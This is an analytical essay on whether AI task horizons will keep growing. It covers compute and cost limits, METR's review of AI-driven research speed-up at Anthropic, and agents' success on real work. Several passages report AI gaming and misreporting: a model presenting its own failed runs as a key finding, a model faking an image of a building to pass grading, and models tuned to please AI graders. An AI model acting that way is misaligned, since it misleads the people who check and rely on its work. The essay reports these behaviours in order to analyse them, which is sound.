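Moore's law is the best-known example of a trend sustained by a long series of new techniques. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, as chipmakers replaced manufacturing methods that had reached their limits. Forecasts based on the limits of the method then in use would repeatedly have predicted the end of the trend too early.

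But the steady pace required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. They found much the same in farming. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, reports that research on corn rose between 6-fold and more than 20-fold, but yields grew no faster.

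One objection is that chip research also pursued goals other than density, but as What's New Under the Sun points out, density's share of the research would have had to fall from all of it to about 5% to explain the whole 18-fold increase in effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a better objection. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it's hardly surprising that it took more people. The increase in effort could even be considered small relative to the gain in density.

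Machine learning shows a similar pattern. *What's New Under the Sun* describes a 2020 thesis in which Tamay Besiroglu counted how many people wrote papers on computer vision and compared that number with progress on 56 measures. Research effort grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. The results were similar for language and for data arranged as networks.

Moore's law supports the claim that a succession of techniques can sustain exponential growth for decades, but it also suggests that research effort has to grow exponentially to produce them. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings, so the chip industry got about six doublings of density for each doubling of effort. AI seems to be getting much less from each doubling. Tadepalli cites growth in OpenAI's staff of about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, that is fewer than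 three doublings of the horizon per doubling of staff, even with compute growing rapidly.

At that rate, OpenAI's staff grows 18-fold in about three and a half years, an increase that took the chip industry about four decades. Tadepalli also puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the sector at only about 23% a year, so the leading companies must be hiring many people from elsewhere. They can't do that for long, although AI might eventually do part of the research.

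The comparison with Moore's law is also limited because a transistor count means the same thing in every decade, while the time horizon depends on a set of tasks that METR has had to replace. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so choosing it as the example favors the view that growth will continue. In health, the research effort behind each year of life saved has generally risen since about 1990, and nothing forced researchers to make up the difference. The chip industry's record shows that a long succession of new techniques is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is.

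### Chips, power and money

Compute has grown much faster than chip density ever did. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (May 2026), a paper on the energy that computing requires, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2012, doubling every 6.6 months. If that continues, the largest run of 2035 will use about 80,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2026. Even if chips then do 100 times as much work per unit of energy, the run will need about 800 times as much energy. The paper calls such growth feasible if efficiency improves substantially. It also compares the energy use of frontier training with the energy budgets of medium-sized cities and small countries, so power already seriously constrains where companies can build.

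Money may run short sooner. Tadepalli, drawing on *The Price of Progress*, estimates that better hardware increases computation per dollar about 1.3-fold a year. To increase compute fourfold each year, a company therefore has to spend about three times as much each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would lead to one that costs about $29 billion in three years. Research spending has recently grown fast enough, with Tadepalli citing growth of about 3.7-fold a year for experimental compute, but few companies can triple any large expense every year for many years. OpenAI's projection of slower growth from about 2028 is consistent with this. Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that the expansion would slow because data centres would take increasingly long to build.

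Developers can shift some compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume that OpenAI uses about a tenth of its research compute for training and the rest for experiments. Raising training's share to half would make the largest training run five times as big without new chips. With a γ of 0.45, this would double the horizon, but only once, and it would leave just over half as much compute for finding new techniques.

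Even a moderate slowdown in spending growth would matter. If spending doubled each year, compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if task length doubles every four months when compute grows fivefold a year, the doubling time would then lengthen to nearly seven months, about the pace before 2024.

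## Whether AI is speeding up the search for new techniques

If agents do part of the research, each better model can help find the techniques that improve the next one. Task length might then keep growing quickly even if companies can't keep hiring researchers and buying chips at the same rate. The growth model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out this feedback, so its forecasts will be too pessimistic if the feedback is strong. METR looked for this feedback at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that AI was probably already speeding up the company's progress.

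### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data they saw included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pre-training and RL had become, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents, according to the report's list, which thezvi quotes. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

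The main public result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After weighing all its evidence, METR also estimated a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, though with a wide margin of error.

Part of the measured speed-up comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models.

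METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. The 80% estimate is for October 2026, but METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

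So far, AI has mostly assisted researchers and has rarely carried out research alone. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who says promising discoveries have been made because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most ideas fail, so a company that can test ten as easily as it once tested one should find more techniques that work, even if the AI never has a good idea of its own.

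METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as it got more information. Even if there are no bottlenecks in those 12 months, growth in compute could still slow from about 2028, as OpenAI projects.

### What readers have to take on trust

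Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence under an agreement that let it remove any non-public information. METR could disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it gives Anthropic the most reason to hide the details most relevant to whether new techniques will keep arriving.

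Readers must trust METR more for some claims than for others. The index is at least partly public, and outsiders can run similar calculations on released models. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced. Readers can't reconstruct the 80% estimate or the judgment about bottlenecks, however. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 80% estimate is best treated as an informed guess from people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

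Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its public August report credited AI with a large boost to research but denied that the pace had doubled. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger precautions once AI helped it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market launch filing that it has crossed the threshold. This makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data, although both rely on the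 same internal records.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

A ratio of 1.9 can come from fast recent growth or slow earlier growth. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a third faster than METR measured for those years, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out near two.

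Catching up is a serious alternative explanation because it is easier than leading. A company can copy published methods, hire people who know what worked elsewhere and avoid experiments that others have found useless. But this can only last until the company reaches the frontier. A company that starts one year behind and improves 1.9 times as fast as the frontier gains 0.9 years on the leaders each year, so it catches up after about 13 months. If it keeps up the pace after that, catching up can't be the reason. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is now one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic's progress over the next year should be a good test.

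Toby Ord makes a different objection, which Rodriguez calls the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't fully answer this, because a company's compute can grow steadily while its models benefit in jumps. A large jump soon after October 2025 would make the line look steeper. The researcher Buck Shlegeris counters that METR relied mainly on evidence it couldn't publish. METR says this evidence, which readers can't check, made it take the doubling more seriously.

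The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Companies buy more than training compute, and more researchers, RL environments or experiments could also speed up progress without any help from AI. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This is a good argument against a single burst of hiring as the explanation, but it is weaker against spending that grows faster every year, which could sustain the acceleration.

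AI's contribution is also hard to separate from the effect of spending, because agents cost money to run. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents and they complete ten times as many experiments, AI did the work but a larger budget made it possible. This progress would slow when the budget stopped growing, even if METR's 80% were exactly right.

The gap between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a good deal for the supply of techniques. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, it would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, before METR's report persuaded him that he had been seriously wrong.

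### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the company's work. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised a staff survey for similar reasons, including the small sample and the framing of the questions.

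The two figures can be compatible even if the staff are right about the tasks they had in mind. AI may make one part of research far faster while another part hardly changes. In a July note on researcher productivity, METR (2026) expresses this with a standard economic formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times as productive a researcher becomes. β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times as fast coding becomes. σ describes how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. When σ is 0, extra code can't substitute for that work at all, and when σ is 1, the formula reduces to g^β. The table shows U when coding becomes eight times as fast.

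| Time spent on coding before AI | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and can't substitute for the other work, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa of METR used this model to argue that an eightfold increase in merged code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. The amount of code is an awkward measure of productivity because researchers may spend more of their time on coding once it becomes more productive, and some of the extra code may be for things that weren't worth doing before.

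METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomized pilot experiment, which avoids relying on people's impressions. Participants each had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Fable 5, from June. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

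Random assignment makes it much less likely that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, whose result can be timed, and it compared two AI models without including a group that worked unaided, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI speeds up research in total. The 1.8 also measures human time, not how much better the final scripts were. If the Opus 4.6 group made little progress in its last few hours, a slightly better script would have been enough to save a lot of time.

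Evidence from ordinary software work is less encouraging. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about a natural experiment. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June, and for about two and a half weeks its users mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Their work was accepted into shared code at almost the same rate as before. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect than upgrading to a better one.

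This is consistent with METR's pilot because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, and the amount of merged work depends on reviewers as well as on how fast people write code. It suggests that a better model can save time on a fixed task without producing more finished work. Research could have the same problem if experiments must wait for chips.

### How strong the feedback must be

A faster pace of research doesn't by itself keep techniques coming. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, each further percentage improvement in algorithms takes more work than the last, so AI has to raise research productivity fast enough to make up for this. Their equation needs only one more term:

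dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × A^φ × E^λ

A is again the quality of the algorithms and E is experimental compute. In this equation, β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The new exponent φ is the percentage by which research productivity rises when AI's algorithms improve by 1%. With fixed compute, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ−β). This rate falls over time if φ is below β, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if φ is above β.

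For example, let β be 0.5, so that a fourfold improvement in algorithms makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve, compared with their initial rate, if compute didn't grow.

| Research productivity gained per fourfold improvement | Pace after one fourfold improvement | Pace after two |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 25% |
| 1.5× | 75% | 56% |
| 2× | 100% | 100% |
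| 3× | 150% | 225% |

In the second row, AI makes researchers 50% more productive after the first improvement and more than twice as productive after the second. Progress would still be slowing, even though these gains would look impressive from inside the company. The feedback sustains itself only from the third row down, and only while each new improvement raises productivity by as much as the last.

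METR's finding doesn't show which row applies. If compute keeps growing, feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. The long-run growth rate of algorithms is then λ/(β − φ) times that of experimental compute, compared with λ/β without feedback. Feedback therefore doubles the growth rate when φ is half of β and triples it when φ is two thirds of β.

METR's result would require progress from algorithms to become about three times as fast. Suppose algorithms used to supply 46% of progress, as Tadepalli estimates, and compute's contribution stayed the same. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, the part from algorithms has to grow from 0.46 to 1.36 times the old total rate. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, feedback two thirds as strong as the threshold could eventually produce it. Stronger feedback that had only recently begun could also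 produce it, but would lead to a very different future.

A shortage of compute could also stop the feedback abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues study when such feedback sustains itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their appendix includes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing beyond a level set by compute. AI researchers could then keep finding improvements that the company lacks the chips to benefit from. METR saw no sign that Anthropic was close to such a limit, but Anthropic's compute was still growing at the time.

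φ could also change. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude did about a quarter of Anthropic's research work end to end under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. If the pace is currently limited by people choosing experiments and checking results, automating those tasks could raise φ sharply.

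But the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. METR warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time. If it takes twice as long, people save no time.

### What a faster index means for task length

If each point on the capability index multiplied the time horizon by the same factor, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would make the horizon double 1.9 times as fast. A six-month doubling time would shorten to just over three months. Growth would still be exponential, and the doubling time would keep shrinking only if the index kept accelerating.

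The horizons METR has measured for Claude models show a smaller speedup than that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from one hour to 5 hours 20 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. It then roughly tripled in the four and a half months between the release of Opus 4.5 and the announcement of Mythos Preview, doubling about every 2.8 months, or 1.3 times as fast. If the pace had become 1.9 times as fast, Mythos Preview would have had a horizon of about 26 hours.

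This is weak evidence against the speed-up because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. The comparison stops before the three unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it can't show whether those three have longer horizons than the trend predicts.

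The longest horizon at any time also depends on which company is ahead. If Anthropic improved faster while behind its rivals, the frontier would not have sped up until Anthropic overtook them. Epoch AI's index of the best models has risen steadily since September 2024, which fits this explanation. An acceleration now confined to one company's internal models may still show up in the public trend in 2027, when those models or their successors are released.

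Both the index and the time horizon rely heavily on tasks with clear goals and easily graded results, so they could overstate progress on messier work. They could also understate progress, because a benchmark can miss progress on harder problems when its hardest questions are too easy. Rodriguez relays METR's point that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

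This limitation applies to the feedback as well. It is easier to check whether a training script runs faster than whether a research direction deserves the next month of a company's chips. If AI improves much faster at work that is easy to check, the pace of research will increasingly depend on how quickly people can do the rest. The models that lead Epoch AI's index may not be ready to replace those people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on the institute's own tasks and found that neither met its standard for an employee.

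## Whether the gains carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically

A program can check whether repaired software passes its tests, but not whether a research project was worth starting. Only people can judge that, and they may have to wait months to find out. Most of the evidence for fast growth comes from tasks that a program can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that even the doubled pace at Anthropic is measured by scores on well-specified tests. If new techniques increase only the length of checkable tasks that agents can complete, METR's horizon could keep doubling every few months while agents still need people for the rest of a project.

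### Narrow practice or general skill

RL strengthens whatever the scorer rewards. A model that practises on code with tests gets better at passing tests, but it gets no direct practice at deciding which feature to build or noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. It may also learn to treat meeting the scorer's standard as the whole job. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from late 2026. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is only one commentator's impression, supported mostly by other users' reactions.

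Gains on automatically checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that require judgment because both require many of the same skills. An agent that has learned to plan a repair, notice that it isn't working and try something else can do the same when it writes a market report. Most judgment tasks also contain a lot of checkable work. A research project, for example, may take a week of coding and data analysis for every hour spent choosing the question.

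Partial transfer can look like full transfer for a while. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent chooses a good experiment and gets the code right, and the agent chooses well 40% of the time. If its rate of correct code rises from 25% to 50%, its overall success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, just as it would if its judgment had improved. But even perfect code can't raise the overall rate above 40%, so projects of this kind would stay outside the agent's 50% horizon until it learned to choose better experiments.

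Existing benchmarks give some support to the narrow view. Epoch AI found acceleration in measures made up mostly of programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Recent training may have helped less even with the unusual coding tasks in WeirdML, although a program can score them.

Still, checkability can't be the only factor. Agents lag at operating a computer by sight even when a program can check the result, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. In a January note, METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. The METR note's author wrote that he still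 didn't know why.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's report. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use.

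The change in rating suggests that judgment has improved at least somewhat. But we can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and a count of useful designs can stay at zero even while the designs improve. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read and score every attempt, which costs more than running software tests.

Designing evaluations is demanding because the designer has to predict what future models will find hard and how they might cheat. Failing at it doesn't show that models would fail at more ordinary judgments, such as deciding whether a draft is ready to send.

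### Success inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents doing real work rather than tasks written for a test. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, in September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates by task length for January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

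OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts research tasks by how many hours of human work they would probably need. Both the hours and the success rates are estimates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes success as completing the task without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
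|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the estimates are sound, the task length at which agents have a success rate of about 25% more than doubled in seven months.

The next table gives rough estimates of the growth at other success rates. It uses METR's type of curve, drawn through the two results for each month, and treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges).

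| Success rate | Length in March | Length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The same data thus imply fast growth in task length at a 50% success rate but very slow growth at 80%. The October curve is flatter because the agents' log-odds of success rose more on the longer tasks. METR's curves have also become flatter, so the flattening is not unique to real work.

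The 80% row is by far the least reliable, because it extends a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be less than eight months. The 50% horizon would change by only about six minutes.

Success rates also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In a broader breakdown for August to October, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

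We would expect a different order if checkability decided where agents do well, since tests can catch many faults in serving code, while no program can determine whether a message to colleagues made the right point. The communication tasks may have been shorter, and these figures don't adjust for length. Another possible explanation is that serving code belongs to a large existing system whose history and unwritten rules a newcomer doesn't know.

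However, OpenAI's agents also had trouble with research judgment and experiment planning, according to TechRadar. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If OpenAI counted some of this flawed work as successful, the true success rates are lower than it estimates.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

Naam uses the company data to argue that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, counting about five points as one doubling. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the horizons for research work.

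Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools. These adjustments make the gap smaller, so they can't have caused it. The two-point curve above also gives 16 minutes without any adjustment, but it is too fragile for the match to mean much. Leaving out impossible tasks is fair, since no person could have done them either. The case for leaving out ambiguous tasks is weaker, because a good employee would ask what the request meant or make a sensible guess, and that is part of the judgment in question.

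Much of the gap may arise because METR and the companies base task lengths on different kinds of workers. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI and Google estimated an experienced employee's time, this difference alone would reduce the gaps to between twofold and eightfold. Naam acknowledges the difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but argues that it is too small to explain the gaps.

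Measuring at 80% success rather than 50% also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the two-point curve gives OpenAI's agents a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October, about a seventh of the 16 hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's newest models might do better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, so the true gap could be somewhat larger than sevenfold, but is probably well below 33-fold.

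If the gap stays constant, even a 33-fold gap only delays growth by about five doublings, or 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update. Naam accepts this reasoning and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

His claim about growth therefore matters much more. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening. One possible reason is that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which leaves out work that looks hopeless for longer. Horizons could grow faster on those tasks than on the ones employees happen to have.

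However, four months is a short time to establish this. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should grow about 2.2-fold over that period. On the October curve, a doubling would raise an 80% success rate on a task to only about 86%, so an error of six percentage points could hide a whole doubling.

Changes in what researchers delegate could easily cause such an error. Suppose agents improve from 80% to 86% on the tasks researchers used to give them, and the researchers also start delegating harder tasks of the same length, on which the agents succeed half the time. If a sixth of all tasks are of the harder kind, the overall success rate is still about 80%, and the horizon appears not to have grown. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent computation per day in October than in September, measured at list prices, which suggests that habits were changing quickly. Researchers who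 learn where agents fail may also stop giving them those tasks, which would make the horizon appear to grow more than it did.

Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to test the claim about growth. OpenAI's data support the claim somewhat at 80% success but much less at 50%, where the doubling time of roughly five months is only moderately longer than METR's. A longer series with a fixed set of task types would be far more informative. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, but Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret this.

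Agents can be useful even if their 80% horizon is short. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. People can reject bad attempts and correct nearly good ones, so they benefit from agents that often fail when working alone. But these answers measure how useful agents are to people who supervise them, while task length is supposed to measure what an agent can finish unsupervised.

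### Work that people grade

Epoch AI tested whether agents could meet the standard it expects of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the trial in *The Epoch Brief* in October. It covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff scored the work against a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

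*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

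GPT-6 Astra made a more revealing mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and produced a report, but spotting the mistake required asking whether the result made sense.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own capability index. This is good evidence that a high index score doesn't make a model a capable employee, at least at a small research institute, but not that models have stopped improving at such work.

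Epoch's method tends to hide improvement because it removes tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In an earlier trial, Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch. The AI failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

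An all-or-nothing standard can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the agent meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% it meets them all 35% of the time, and at 97%, 74% of the time. In practice some requirements are much harder than others, as Hong and colleagues point out. Models can already propose promising research directions, for example, but struggle to turn them into workable experiments. The last few requirements may therefore take much longer to meet than the first ones.

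The Remote Labor Index shows change over time better. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. People at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began and 16.1% about eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The later score belongs to Fable 5, which the Center could evaluate on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, its score would be 14.6%.

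On the log-odds scale that METR's curve uses, going from 2.5% to 16.1% is as large a gain as going from 27% to 73%. This gain is probably the best evidence that recent progress extends beyond automatically scored work. It doesn't establish that skills transferred from coding, because developers may also have trained models on design work or on operating graphical programs. The Center also ran the recent models in commercial coding scaffolds that it had extended to control such programs, and the scaffolds may have raised the models' scores. The index gives no time horizon, so the gain can't be converted into a doubling time.

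Developers could extend RL to work like this if an AI judge could replace the human graders. The Center tried AI judges, but their scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it submitted was flawed. Catching this required opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, and current agents are poor at using the kind of software needed to do that.

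The AI judge ranked the models in the right order, which is encouraging because many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task. A judge that consistently overrates every attempt can still be useful if it can pick out the best one. However, ranking whole models across hundreds of projects is easier than ranking similar attempts at one project. Training would also reward any attempt that fooled the judge, so fakes like GPT-5.5's picture could become more common as the scores improved.
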